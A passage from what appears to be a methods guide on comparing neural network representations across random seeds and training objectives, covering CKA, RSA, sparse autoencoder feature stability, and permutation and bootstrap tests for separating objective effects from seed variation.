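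These reruns used networks based on All-CNN-C and trained on CIFAR-10, so they were similar to the networks with a consistency of only 44%. The two results are compatible. One would expect about ten shared directions if the reruns had the positions of the ten categories in common and little else. In late layers, the high-variance directions that dominate CKA are largely those that separate the categories, so the score can be high even when the images within each category are arranged differently.

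Measured consistency also depends on the choice of distance. When Mehrer and colleagues used straight-line distances in the last layer of All-CNN-C, consistency rose from 44% to 74%. They suggest that these distances partly reflect how strongly a network responds to each image overall, which can hide finer differences in the pattern of activations.

Other factors may also have raised the liquid networks' scores. These networks trained for only 30 passes, compared with 350 for All-CNN-C, and copies may become less similar with more training. The 800 test films came from ten visibly different scenes, such as pouring and stirring, and the last layer grouped films by scene. Agreement on the scenes alone could account for much of the CKA score. The last layer also had 4,096 units, so chance similarity may have raised the score.

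### Wider networks are more alike

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, tested the effect of width by training groups of five image classifiers with different seeds, scaling every layer from a quarter to seven times its normal width. The PWCCA distance between reruns fell as the networks became wider. To keep layers of different widths comparable, they used a random sample of 128 units from each network's last layer. Sampling should, if anything, make wide networks look less similar, so it can't explain the trend.

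CKA shows the same pattern. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the CKA score between networks trained from different seeds approached 1 as width increased, and early layers did so at smaller widths than later ones.

Morcos and colleagues offer two explanations for why larger networks differ less between seeds. One is that a large network may be more likely to contain a small part that happens to start with good weights, so reruns end up relying on similar parts. The other comes from the theory of very wide networks, in which each unit behaves like a random draw from the same distribution. Small samples of units can look quite different from each other, but very large ones cover nearly the same range.

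Width may also partly explain why All-CNN-7 was more consistent than All-CNN-C. All-CNN-7's layers have up to 1,024 channels (sets of units that detect the same feature at different positions), while All-CNN-C's layers have at most 192, and its last layer has only 10. The two networks also differ in depth and optimiser, so this comparison can't show whether width contributed.

Width can change what a layer represents as well as how well reruns agree. van Assen and colleagues froze the lower layers of a network trained on films of liquids and retrained the last hidden layer with 15 units instead of 4,096. The error in predicting people's viscosity judgements hardly changed (2.26 against 2.30 on a 16-point scale), but the narrow layer arranged the films almost entirely by viscosity, while the wide one also separated them by scene. A baseline measured on a wide layer may therefore include agreement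 between reruns on features that a narrow layer doesn't represent.

### Stricter and looser matching

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared reruns of four image classifiers. They mapped one network's activations onto the other's in three ways, using an unrestricted linear transformation, the best rotation, or a one-to-one pairing of units, and then correlated the matched activations.

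Agreement between networks trained from different seeds fell with depth, whether they were compared using linear transformation, rotation or one-to-one matching. Linear transformation scored only slightly higher than rotation, so allowing the activations to be stretched as well added little. One-to-one matching scored considerably lower. The correlation was between 0.72 and 0.83 in each network's most similar layer, usually an early one, and between 0.20 and 0.29 in its least similar layer.

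Even these lower scores reflect some agreement between individual units. Randomly rotating one network's activations nearly always lowered the one-to-one scores, but it made no difference in vision transformers. Reruns of those networks arranged the images similarly but showed no detectable tendency to use the same units for the same features.

Kapoor and colleagues tested reruns trained on ImageNet on 17 sets of unusual images, such as silhouettes and sketches. The early layers agreed about as well as on ordinary photographs, but the later layers agreed less. The direction of these effects was consistent across architectures. However, the researchers generally trained just two networks of each kind, and their error bars show variation between subsets of images or between image sets, so the study provides little evidence of how much one pair of reruns may differ from another.

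### Whole representations in language models

The decline with depth may not carry over to language models. When Kapoor and colleagues compared reruns of Pythia-160m on a set of English sentences, agreement stayed high from the first layer to the last. The transformer architecture can't be the whole explanation, because vision transformers in the same study became less alike with depth.

Agreement also peaked early, after about 8 to 10 billion training tokens. It then levelled off or fell slightly, although the model kept getting better at predicting the next word up to 300 billion tokens.

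Reruns of Yang and colleagues' two-layer transformers had plain correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 with each other. These correspond to a consistency of about 50% to 60%, which is within the range for image classifiers. Reruns that learned grammaticality from a reward signal had similar correlations, 0.73 in the first layer and 0.70 in the second.

Reruns with fairly similar representations can still give different results in later analyses. Yang and colleagues also mapped where each network's representations matched brain activity in people learning the same artificial language. The maps from different reruns correlated at about 0.86 for the prediction network but only 0.11 to 0.13 for the grammar network, even though the grammar network's reruns had slightly more similar representations.

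Model size affects agreement between outputs too. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far reruns differed in the probabilities they gave to the next token. Early in training the predictions quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply. Later they began to converge again, faster in larger models, though smaller models never reached this phase. Reruns also agreed better on frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rarer tokens and content words. These results concern outputs, but they are a reason to check whether a baseline for representations also changes with model size and kind of word.

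### Single units in language models

Whole layers can be similar across networks even when very few of their individual units match. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the method of Gurnee and colleagues to five reruns of the small GPT-2 model at three points in training. The share of units with a close counterpart in another rerun rose only from 4.7% to 5.7% across those points. The share also depends heavily on the cutoff for a close counterpart. At the last point, lowering the required excess correlation from 0.5 to 0.4 doubled the share to 11.3%, and raising it to 0.6 reduced the share to 2.4%.

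The units that recur across seeds seem to be unusually important. Setting all of them to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the other units, about 95% of the total, had little effect. Much of this difference may come from the first layer, where removing the recurring units did far more damage than in any other layer. Still, a low percentage of matching units does not mean that reruns share little of what matters for their predictions.

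### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor candidate for matching. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that breaks a layer's activations into simpler parts. It works in two steps:

1. An encoder turns the activations for a token into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero.
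2. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up fixed directions, one for each number in the list that isn't zero.

Training makes the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible while keeping the list sparse. Each position in the list is a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the text that activates it. For example, one feature might respond to percentage signs and another to adverbs such as "often".

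In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with different seeds on the same layer of Pythia-160m. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

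The language model was the same each time, so these differences come entirely from the autoencoder's seed. If a researcher trained one autoencoder on each of two language models and found that 40% of the features matched, the mismatch could come from the autoencoders alone. To separate differences between autoencoders from differences between language models, the researcher would need to train the language model several times and train several autoencoders on each resulting model. The researcher would also need to match features from different training runs by the tokens that activate them, because their directions can't be compared directly.

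Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues explain part of the mismatch in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and next-word prediction much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their being active less often.

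The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every autoencoder. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Many different sets of directions can describe the points in a plane, and autoencoders with different seeds learned different sets. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the other 80 nearly always did. The experiment shows that this explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

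The share of unstable features also depends on the autoencoder's design and how long it is trained. An older design that penalises large feature values had almost no unstable features (0.3% to 0.6%), but it reconstructed the activations less accurately than the main design, which keeps only the 64 largest values. Training the main design for longer reduced its unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

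### What to expect, and why to measure it again

For image networks, the results suggest roughly the following agreement between reruns:

| What is compared | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| High-variance directions (linear CKA) | close to 1 | 0.90 in the liquid networks, and closer to 1 in very wide networks |
| Distances between category averages (squared correlation) | high | 88% in All-CNN-C |
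| Distances between single images (squared correlation) | high | 44% to 84% |
| Units matched one to one (correlation) | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

In language models, depth may matter less, but the gap between whole representations and single units is at least as large.

These figures are useful for planning. They suggest, for example, that a study of late layers will need more seeds than one of early layers. But each study still needs its own reruns, because ordinary training choices change the baseline. When Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture and various learning rates, the representations fell into five groups that corresponded to the learning rate. The baseline also depends on the labels, since networks trained on randomly assigned labels were no more similar to each other than to networks trained on correct labels.

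Using a baseline from networks trained with a different dropout rate can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a researcher trains All-CNN-C with 60% dropout on two objectives and finds a last-layer consistency of 50% between them. This is above the published 44% for networks without dropout, so the objective seems to make no difference. But reruns with dropout that change only the seed would score about 65%, 15 points higher than the score between objectives. Conversely, if networks trained without dropout score 44% both within and between objectives, comparing them with the 65% baseline would wrongly suggest that the objective has a large effect.

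## Testing whether the objective matters more than the seed

After scoring every pair of networks in the grid, the researcher may find that the between-objective similarity is lower than the seed baseline. Scores vary from pair to pair, so this gap could be due to chance. The researcher needs to know how large the objective's effect is compared with the seed's, and how often a gap that large would appear if the objective made no difference.

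### Why 25 pairs are not 25 observations

A grid with five seeds for each of two objectives gives 25 cross-objective scores and 20 same-objective scores. Scores from pairs that share a network are not independent, so comparing the two groups with a t-test would violate one of the test's assumptions. A t-test checks whether two averages differ by more than the scatter of the scores would lead one to expect.

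Suppose half of the variance in the cross-objective scores comes from differences between individual networks and the other half is specific to each pair. Averaging over 25 pairs divides the pair-specific half by 25 but the network half by only 5, because there are five networks on each side. The average is then about as precise as an average of 8 independent scores. Some of this error cancels in the difference between the cross-objective and same-objective averages, since an unusual network also scores low against its own reruns, but a t-test on pairs can still give badly wrong results.

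For example, suppose that training can end in either of two solutions, for reasons unrelated to the objective, and that five of the ten networks have reached each. Pairs with the same solution have a similarity of about 0.90 and pairs with different solutions about 0.70, with a scatter of 0.02. If all the networks for objective A happen to have one solution and all those for objective B the other, the t-test gives a p-value far below one in a billion. The p-value is meant to be the probability of a result at least this extreme if the objective made no difference, but the actual probability of this coincidence is 1 in 126, because there are only 126 ways to divide ten networks into two groups of five.

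Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare people's brain activity. *Inter-subject synchrony as an index of functional specialization in early childhood* correlated the brain activity of every pair of 67 participants. Each participant therefore appeared in 66 pairs, which the statistical model accounted for with a separate term for each participant. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* used t-tests for independent data but preferred permutation tests when the same people appeared in both comparisons being contrasted. A grid of ten networks is too small to estimate reliably how much individual networks vary, so a permutation test is the simpler choice there.

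Adding more human participants or more samples of inputs does not replace training more networks. Yang and colleagues used t-tests across 102 language learners to compare how well the prediction and grammar networks matched human judgements. A small p-value here suggests that other learners would give the same result with those networks, but not that retrained networks would. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) drew 64 overlapping samples of inputs from each set of activations and found that treating them as independent greatly exaggerated the significance of the results.

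### Separating the two effects

With CKA, it is possible to calculate separately how much of the difference between networks comes from the objective and how much from the seed. CKA compares two centred tables of dot products. If each table is divided by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, every network becomes a point at distance 1 from the origin, in a space with one dimension for each entry of the table. The CKA of two networks is the dot product of their points, so the squared distance between them is

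d² = 1 + 1 − 2 × CKA = 2(1 − CKA)

Let M_A be the average point over all possible reruns of objective A, and M_B the same for objective B. Let s_A be the mean similarity between reruns of A, s_B the mean similarity between reruns of B, and s_AB the mean similarity between a run of A and a run of B.

1. Two reruns of A vary independently around M_A, so their average dot product is that of M_A with itself: s_A = ‖M_A‖². In the same way, s_B = ‖M_B‖².
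2. The average dot product of an A network and a B network is s_AB = M_A · M_B.
3. The squared distance between the two averages, or the **separation**, is therefore ‖M_A − M_B‖² = **s_A + s_B − 2s_AB**.
4. Every network's point has length 1, so the average squared distance of an A network from M_A is 1 − s_A. This is the seed variance for A, and 1 − s_B is the seed variance for B.

Suppose s_A = 0.90, s_B = 0.84 and s_AB = 0.70. The separation is 0.90 + 0.84 − 1.40 = 0.34, and the seed variances are 0.10 and 0.16. These three numbers add to 0.60, which is the average squared distance between an A network and a B network, 2(1 − 0.70). The objective therefore accounts for 0.34 of that distance and the two seeds for 0.26.

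The separation is always twice the gap between the seed baseline (0.87 here) and the between-objective similarity. Calculating it from the three mean scores is better than averaging the five tables for each objective and measuring the distance between the averages. Those averages still contain some seed variation, which would raise the result here from 0.34 to about 0.39.

The formula also works for debiased CKA, which uses corrected tables, and for RSA. An RSA correlation is the dot product of two lists of distances (or of their ranks) after centring each list and scaling it to length 1.

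### How much of the variation the objective explains

Anderson (2001), in *A new method for non-parametric multivariate analysis of variance*, developed a test for whether groups of ecological sites differ in their mix of species. The test, now called PERMANOVA, needs only the distances between pairs of sites, because the sum of squared distances from a set of points to their average equals the sum of squared distances between all pairs of points, divided by the number of points.

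In the example, the squared distances are 0.20 between two A networks, 0.32 between two B networks and 0.60 between an A network and a B network. With five seeds per objective:

1. The 10 A pairs add up to 2.0, the 10 B pairs to 3.2 and the 25 cross-objective pairs to 15.0.
2. The total variation is the sum over all pairs divided by the number of networks: 20.2 / 10 = 2.02.
3. The variation between seeds is the sum over same-objective pairs divided by the number of seeds: 5.2 / 5 = 1.04.
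4. The remaining 0.98, or 49% of the total, is the variation between objectives.
5. The test statistic, called pseudo-F, divides the variation between objectives by the number of objectives minus one, and the variation between seeds by the number of networks minus the number of objectives. It is the ratio of the two results: (0.98 / 1) / (1.04 / 8) = 7.5.

Some of the 49% is due to chance. Even if the objective had no effect, it would account for about one ninth of the variation on average, because the averages of two small groups are almost never identical. With the same mean scores and many more seeds, the share would fall towards 40%.

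Pseudo-F also depends on the number of seeds n. For two objectives with n seeds each, it equals

F = 1 + n × separation / ((1 − s_A) + (1 − s_B))

The test statistic would be 14.1 instead of 7.5 with ten seeds per objective and the same scores. Because it depends on the number of seeds, it is useful for the test but not for measuring the size of the effect. The separation is a better measure of that.

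Anderson's method accepts any measure of distance, but *DTH* notes that pseudo-F can be negative when the distances don't correspond to points in ordinary space. The method squares the distances it receives, so for CKA the researcher should enter √(2(1 − CKA)), not 1 − CKA.

### Shuffling the objective labels

To find out whether a pseudo-F of 7.5 could be luck, the researcher compares it with the values that arise when the objective labels are assigned to networks at random:

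1. Calculate pseudo-F with the true labels.
2. Label any five of the ten networks A and the other five B, and calculate pseudo-F again. The similarity scores stay the same, and only their division into same-objective and cross-objective pairs changes.
3. Repeat this for every possible division of the networks.
4. The p-value is the share of divisions, including the true one, with a pseudo-F at least as high as the true one.

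Each network keeps all nine of its scores when its label changes, so the test accounts for the dependence between pairs. If the objective had no effect, every division would be equally likely to have the highest pseudo-F.

Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs to test whether two networks are related at all. The test here keeps the inputs matched and checks whether the networks' objectives help explain which networks are similar.

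The number of possible divisions limits how small the p-value can be. Anderson gives this number as (an)! / (a! (n!)ᵃ) for a objectives with n seeds each:

| Seeds per objective | Smallest p-value, two objectives | Smallest p-value, three objectives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/15 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 1/280 |
| 4 | 1/35 | 1/5,775 |
| 5 | 1/126 | 1/126,126 |
| 6 | 1/462 | about 1 in 2.9 million |

With two objectives and three seeds each, no result can reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, however large the effect. With four seeds each, a result can reach it only if the true division has the highest pseudo-F of the 35 possible divisions. With five, the true division can rank as low as sixth and the result will still be significant.

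Testing several layers requires more seeds or a different procedure. If the researcher tests 12 layers and divides the 0.05 threshold by 12 to correct for multiple tests, each layer needs a p-value below 0.0042, which five seeds can't provide. One solution is to relabel the networks in the same way for all layers, record the highest pseudo-F across layers for each relabeling, and compare the highest value under the true labels with these. The smallest possible p-value is then still 1/126, which is below 0.05.

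With a very large set of networks, researchers can try to predict each network's objective from the objectives of its nearest neighbours in representation space. If the predictions are right more often than chance, the objective has affected the representations. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) applied this test to 1,800 networks trained to compress and reconstruct images, using six objectives, six settings for each objective and 50 seeds. The paper also tried to predict the seed in this way, to check whether the starting weights had a lasting effect.

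### When networks share a seed

Freely shuffling the objective labels assumes that, if the objective had no effect, any two networks would be interchangeable. With matched seeds, this assumption fails if the starting weights leave a trace, because two networks that share a seed are then unusually alike. The true labels always put such a pair in different groups, but many shuffles put it in the same group. This makes the shuffled groups look more distinct than they should, so the test can miss a real effect.

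When two objectives are trained from matched seeds, the permutation test can swap labels only between networks that share a seed. The manual of a statistics program from the University of Oslo describes the same rule for repeated measurements of the same subjects. Five matched seeds allow 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the labels, but swapping all the labels at once leaves pseudo-F unchanged, so only 16 are distinct and the smallest possible p-value is 1/16. Reaching 0.05 takes at least six matched seeds, which lower the minimum to 1/32. Matching seeds can make the effect of the objective easier to see, but it leaves fewer permutations for the test.

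Malhotra and colleagues' results may show what happens without this restriction. They fine-tuned language models on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture, and summarised each layer by 41 numbers describing clusters and loops in its activations. For each of three models, they trained three seeds per objective and tested whether the objectives differed by shuffling the labels of the nine runs. They found no sign of a difference in the first 50 training steps (p = 0.92, 0.93 and 0.998).

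These p-values are suspiciously high. If the seeds were independent and the objective had no effect, all three would be at least 0.92 only about once in 2,000 experiments. But the researchers used the same random seeds for every objective, so each group contained one run from each seed. This would make the groups more alike than randomly chosen groups, and could produce p-values close to 1 even if the objective had a small effect. Swapping objective labels only between runs with the same seed would give 36 distinct arrangements and a fairer test.

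Malhotra and colleagues also conclude that the objectives become distinguishable by the end of training. However, their extra seeds cover only the early steps. The later steps have one run per objective, and they point out that this makes a permutation test impossible, because relabelling three single runs doesn't change how far apart they are. Their later result therefore shows that the three runs differed, but not that the objective caused the difference.

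Using the same seeds for each objective also lets researchers estimate how consistently a seed affects the result. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, trained networks to recognise imagined movements from recordings of brain activity. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded similar representations for different people, and tried four weights for this term with the same three seeds. The seed accounted for 57–69% of the variance in their measures of the representations, compared with about 18% expected if it had no consistent effect. Without the added term, one measure ranged from 0.252 to 0.456 across seeds, while raising the term's weight from 0 to 30 lowered the measure's average by only 0.074.

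Researchers sometimes need to shuffle whole groups of networks. Anderson describes an experiment with pairs of wooden panels attached to sticks, where both panels on a stick had the same size and time in the water. To test the effects of size and time, the shuffling had to keep the two panels on each stick together. Similarly, if a researcher fine-tunes five copies of one pretrained model on grammar and five copies of another on sentiment, the networks form only two independent groups. If the researcher shuffled the ten networks freely, they would mistake a difference between the pretrained models for an effect of the task. If every pretrained model is fine-tuned on both tasks, the researcher can instead shuffle the task labels within each pretrained model.

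### When one objective is only more variable

Two objectives may lead to the same typical representation but differ in how much their reruns vary. One might produce nearly the same representation every time, while the other produces representations scattered more widely around the typical one.

Comparing the similarity between two objectives with the rerun similarity of only one of them can mislead. Hermann and Lampinen's shape networks had a rerun similarity of 0.62, and their texture networks had one of 0.41. If the two objectives had the same typical arrangement and differed only in how much reruns scatter around it, the expected similarity between a shape network and a texture network would be √(0.62 × 0.41), or about 0.50. Compared only with the shape networks' 0.62, this would look like a difference in the typical arrangement.

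More generally, dividing the between-objective similarity by √(s_A × s_B) estimates how similar the two typical arrangements would be without variation from seeds. A value near 1 means the objectives differ at most in their spread. In the earlier example, the value is 0.70 / √(0.90 × 0.84) = 0.81, so the typical arrangements differ.

A difference in spread alone can produce a small separation, because more scattered points have a shorter average. This separation is (√s_A − √s_B)², which is about 0.02 for the shape and texture networks and 0.001 in the earlier example, where the observed separation was 0.34.

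Unequal spread can also distort the permutation test. Anderson, Walsh and colleagues (2017), in *Some solutions to the multivariate Behrens–Fisher problem for dissimilarity-based analyses*, simulated groups with the same average but different variances, and counted how often the test wrongly found a difference at the 0.05 threshold. A reliable test should do so about 5% of the time. The table shows the results when one group had ten times the variance of the other:

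| Group sizes | Group with more variance | False positives, ordinary pseudo-F | False positives, modified pseudo-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | either | 4.6% and 5.4% | the same |
| 20 and 40 | smaller | 25.8% | 4.9% |
| 20 and 60 | smaller | 44.6% | 6.0% |
| 20 and 40 | larger | 0.2% | 4.1% |
| 20 and 60 | larger | 0.0% | 6.8% |

With equal group sizes, the ordinary test's false positive rate stays close to 5%. This is a good reason to train the same number of seeds for each objective and to replace failed runs instead of dropping them. The simulations did not include groups smaller than ten, so they are a less certain guide for a grid with five seeds.

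If the group sizes are unequal, the modified pseudo-F is safer. It divides the variation between objectives by

(1 − n_A/N)(1 − s_A) + (1 − n_B/N)(1 − s_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of networks for the two objectives and N is the total. This estimates the seed variance of each objective separately instead of pooling them. Anderson and colleagues also tested ANOSIM, a popular alternative based on the ranks of the distances. With two groups of 20 and unequal variances, it found a false difference in every simulation, so it is a poor choice for this question.

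Other tests, such as PERMDISP, check only for a difference in spread. *Quantifying the spatiotemporal mechanical dynamics of engineered cardiac microbundles* explains how to combine PERMDISP with PERMANOVA. If only PERMANOVA finds a difference, the group averages probably differ. If both tests do, unequal spread may account for part or all of the PERMANOVA result. With five networks per objective, a test of spread can easily miss a real difference, so it is better to also compare s_A and s_B directly.

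### Different seeds, same images

A comparison can be consistent across seeds and still depend on the particular test inputs. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared four learning rules, which are methods for calculating how each weight should change during training. The rules were backpropagation, the standard method, and three alternatives meant to be more like learning in the brain. Leutenegger trained five seeds of a small image network with each rule and included five untrained networks. He then used RSA to measure how well the networks' representations matched brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 images.

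In the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, each of the five backpropagation networks scored higher than all five untrained networks. The lowest backpropagation score was 0.00865 and the highest untrained score was 0.00725. If we consider only the variation between seeds, this result is as clear as a comparison of five networks with five can give.

Leutenegger then used a bootstrap to estimate how much the result depended on the images. Leutenegger drew 720 images at random from the original 720, allowing repeats, and recalculated every network's score on the same draw, repeating this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences between untrained and backpropagation networks ran from −0.014 to 0.004. This interval includes zero, so a different set of images could plausibly have reversed the order.

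In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, the difference was large enough to pass this check. Untrained networks scored 0.031 higher than networks trained with backpropagation, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.043.

The same problem can arise when we compare networks with each other. All the pairs in a grid use the same test inputs, so if those inputs happen to exaggerate the difference between two objectives, they do so for every seed. Training more networks would make the result look more certain without correcting the exaggeration.

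### Resampling networks and inputs

To include both sources of uncertainty, the researcher can resample the networks and the inputs together:

1. Draw five networks at random from the five for objective A, allowing repeats, and do the same for objective B.
2. Draw a new set of inputs. If the inputs come in groups, such as tokens from the same passage, draw whole groups.
3. Calculate s_A, s_B, s_AB and the separation from these networks and inputs. Leave out any pair that consists of the same network twice, because its score is always 1. If a draw leaves no pairs of different reruns for an objective, draw again.
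4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the separations form the interval.

*Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling* similarly resampled whole subjects with replacement 500 times, each time recalculating the group averages and the correlation between them. Drawing a whole network keeps all its scores together, as relabelling does in the permutation test. If seeds are matched across objectives, the researcher should draw seeds instead of single networks, and include the networks for both objectives each time a seed is drawn.

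When inputs repeat, a researcher using RSA can leave out the distance between an input and its copy, as Leutenegger did. In CKA, copies raise the similarity between unrelated networks, and the usual correction for chance does not remove this effect. A simpler approach is to draw a fresh set of inputs from a large pool each time. This is rarely possible with brain scans, but running a network on more images or sentences takes little compute.

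Resampling only the networks, and then only the inputs, shows which source contributes more to the uncertainty. Suppose the separation has a standard error of 0.04 from the networks and 0.03 from the inputs. The combined standard error is about √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05. Using many more inputs would bring this down to almost 0.04, but reducing it further would require more seeds.

Resampling five networks tends to make the interval too narrow, because five networks rarely include the full range of possible reruns. For a simple average, resampling underestimates the variance by about a fifth. The permutation test is therefore the better way to decide whether the objective has an effect, while the interval gives a rough estimate of the effect's size.

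Neither method accounts for uncertainty from the choice of analysis. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (Leutenegger, 2026) reports that standardising each unit's activations changed the untrained networks' advantage in the primary visual cortex from 0.030 to −0.011, with both intervals excluding zero. Across 28 ways of analysing the same networks and scans, the untrained networks were clearly ahead in 5 and clearly behind in 9, and the other 14 were inconclusive.

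## How much more networks differ when the objective changes

Two studies of language models found that changing the training objective alters representations far more than changing the seed does. In image networks, the objective mostly affects the last few layers, and researchers disagree about whether training methods that use no labels lead to different representations at all.

### Translation, next-word prediction and masked-word prediction

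Voita and colleagues compared these three objectives using transformers with six layers of 512 units. They trained the translation networks on 5.8 million pairs of English and German sentences, and the other networks on only the English sentences from those pairs. A translation network has an encoder, which reads the English sentence, and a decoder, which produces the German one. They compared only the encoder with the other two kinds of network, which have the same architecture as the encoder.

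The researchers ran the networks on 5,000 sentences (more than 100,000 tokens) and calculated the PWCCA distance (one minus the similarity) between layers at the same depth. Networks with different objectives were much further apart than reruns of the same objective. The paper shows this in a graph without exact values and doesn't give the number of reruns, so it is hard to compare the gap with the variation among reruns. But they also trained networks on English–French pairs and on training sets of 2.5 million to 38 million pairs, and they report that their findings held in every case.

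This result is consistent with PWCCA's poor performance in the specificity test on BERT, because that test compared the effect of the seed with the effect of depth. Each transformer layer adds its output to its input, so nearby layers hold much of the same information. Two reruns can therefore be further apart than two layers, and two objectives can be further apart still. Because PWCCA makes reruns look so different, a change of objective must have a large effect to exceed the baseline, which strengthens the result. Chance similarity isn't a concern either, because with 100,000 tokens and 512 units, the correlations between unrelated layers would average less than 0.1.

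Stretching affects PWCCA much less than CKA, so a low PWCCA score suggests that some of the activations in one network are not a weighted sum of the activations in the other. The PWCCA gap is therefore somewhat better evidence of different information than a CKA gap would be, although it doesn't identify the information or show that the networks use it. In *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, a summary of the study, Voita calls the comparison with reruns a "sanity check" on the measure, which PWCCA passed because it responded to more than the randomness of training.

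Each pair of objectives also differed in something besides the objective:

| Pair | What else differed |
|---|---|
| Translation and next-word | access to later words, a decoder and German text for translation |
| Translation and masked-word | length of training, masked inputs, a decoder and German text for translation |
| Next-word and masked-word | access to later words, length of training, masked inputs |

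The masked-word networks trained for a million steps, while the others trained until they stopped improving. This difference can't explain the distance between the translation and next-word networks. It also doesn't explain why the translation and masked-word networks were the closest pair, since they differed in training length.

Voita and colleagues suggest a second reason, besides access to the whole sentence, why the translation and masked-word networks are close. Both have to keep track of the current word, either to translate it or to restore it, while a next-word network has to produce the word that follows. Masked-word networks that cannot use later words could help show which reason matters more. If they were close to the next-word networks, the main reason would be access to the whole sentence, and if they stayed close to the translation networks, it would be the focus on the current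 word.

### Next-word prediction and grammaticality judgement

Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language, and their results can be used to calculate how much of the difference between networks is associated with the objective. The networks had two layers of 768 units. The researchers ran them on 288 phrases and sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and recorded the activations at the last token of each. The first three rows below give the correlations they found between tables of distances. The last two rows give the results of the separation formula, which adds the two rerun similarities and subtracts twice the similarity between objectives.

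| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns of the prediction network | 0.710 | 0.706 |
| Reruns of the grammar network | 0.762 | 0.775 |
| Prediction network and grammar network | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Separation | 1.310 | 1.329 |
| Separation as a share of the squared distance between the two kinds | 71% | 72% |

The seeds account for the remaining 28% to 29%. Without the seed variation, the typical arrangements for the two objectives would correlate at only about 0.11 in layer 1 and 0.10 in layer 2.

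These calculations treat 0.081 and 0.076 as averages over many pairs, but both values appear to come from a single prediction network and a single grammar network, whereas each baseline is an average over 45 pairs. One unusual network could therefore have made the separation look too large. It is unlikely to have produced the whole gap, because the correlation should be about 0.74 if the objective has no effect. Both networks also learned their tasks well. The prediction network generated sentences that were both new and grammatical 91% of the time, and the grammar network judged every validation sentence correctly.

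The researchers trained ten networks with each objective, so they could settle the question by scoring the similarity of all 100 cross-objective pairs. A permutation test could also give a very small p-value, because 20 networks can be divided into two groups of ten in 92,378 ways.

The researchers compared the reruns across objectives only indirectly, using maps of where each network's representations matched brain activity. In layer 1, the reported differences imply a correlation of about −0.11 between the prediction networks' maps and the grammar networks' maps. The grammar networks' maps agree little even with each other, but the correlation should still be about 0.31 if both objectives produced the same typical map. In layer 2, it is −0.15 instead of 0.33. These results suggest that the difference does not depend on one unusual network. However, the researchers fitted the distance tables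 of several kinds of network to the brain data together, which may itself have made the maps less alike.

#### Separating the objective from the training sentences

The prediction networks trained only on grammatical sentences, so the gap between them and the grammar networks could come partly from the training material. To control for quantity, the researchers trained another prediction network on 288 grammatical items instead of 144, as many as the grammar networks used, and it matched brain activity in the same way as the original. But its training material still included no ungrammatical sentences.

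Comparing the grammar network with one that learned both tasks at once gives better evidence about the effect of the objective. The two networks trained on the same mixture of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so the main difference between them was the added prediction task. Their correlation was 0.357 in layer 1 and 0.543 in layer 2, well below the 0.762 and 0.775 for reruns of the grammar network.

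The researchers didn't train reruns of the combined network, so its representations might vary more from seed to seed. For that variation alone to explain the gap, reruns of the combined network would have to correlate at only about 0.17 in layer 1 and 0.38 in layer 2. Every kind of network they did rerun had correlations of about 0.70 or more. Adding the prediction task therefore probably changed the representations, although this comparison too seems to rest on one network of each kind.

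The choice of test sentences may have made the gaps larger. A grammar network has to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and a classifier of this type makes its prediction from the last token, where the researchers recorded the activations. Half of the test sentences are grammatical and half are not, so this distinction could account for much of the grammar network's distance table. Computing the same correlations on only the 144 grammatical sentences would show how much the networks differ in other respects.

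#### Learning the same task from rewards

Yang and colleagues also trained networks to judge grammaticality by reinforcement learning. Each network chose an answer and received a reward that depended on whether the answer was right, whereas in supervised training it would have been given the correct answer. They used a policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded answers more likely.

In a task with only two possible answers, these forms of training are closely related. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Supervised training changes the weights in the direction that increases log p fastest. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is p, and

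gradient of p = p × gradient of log p

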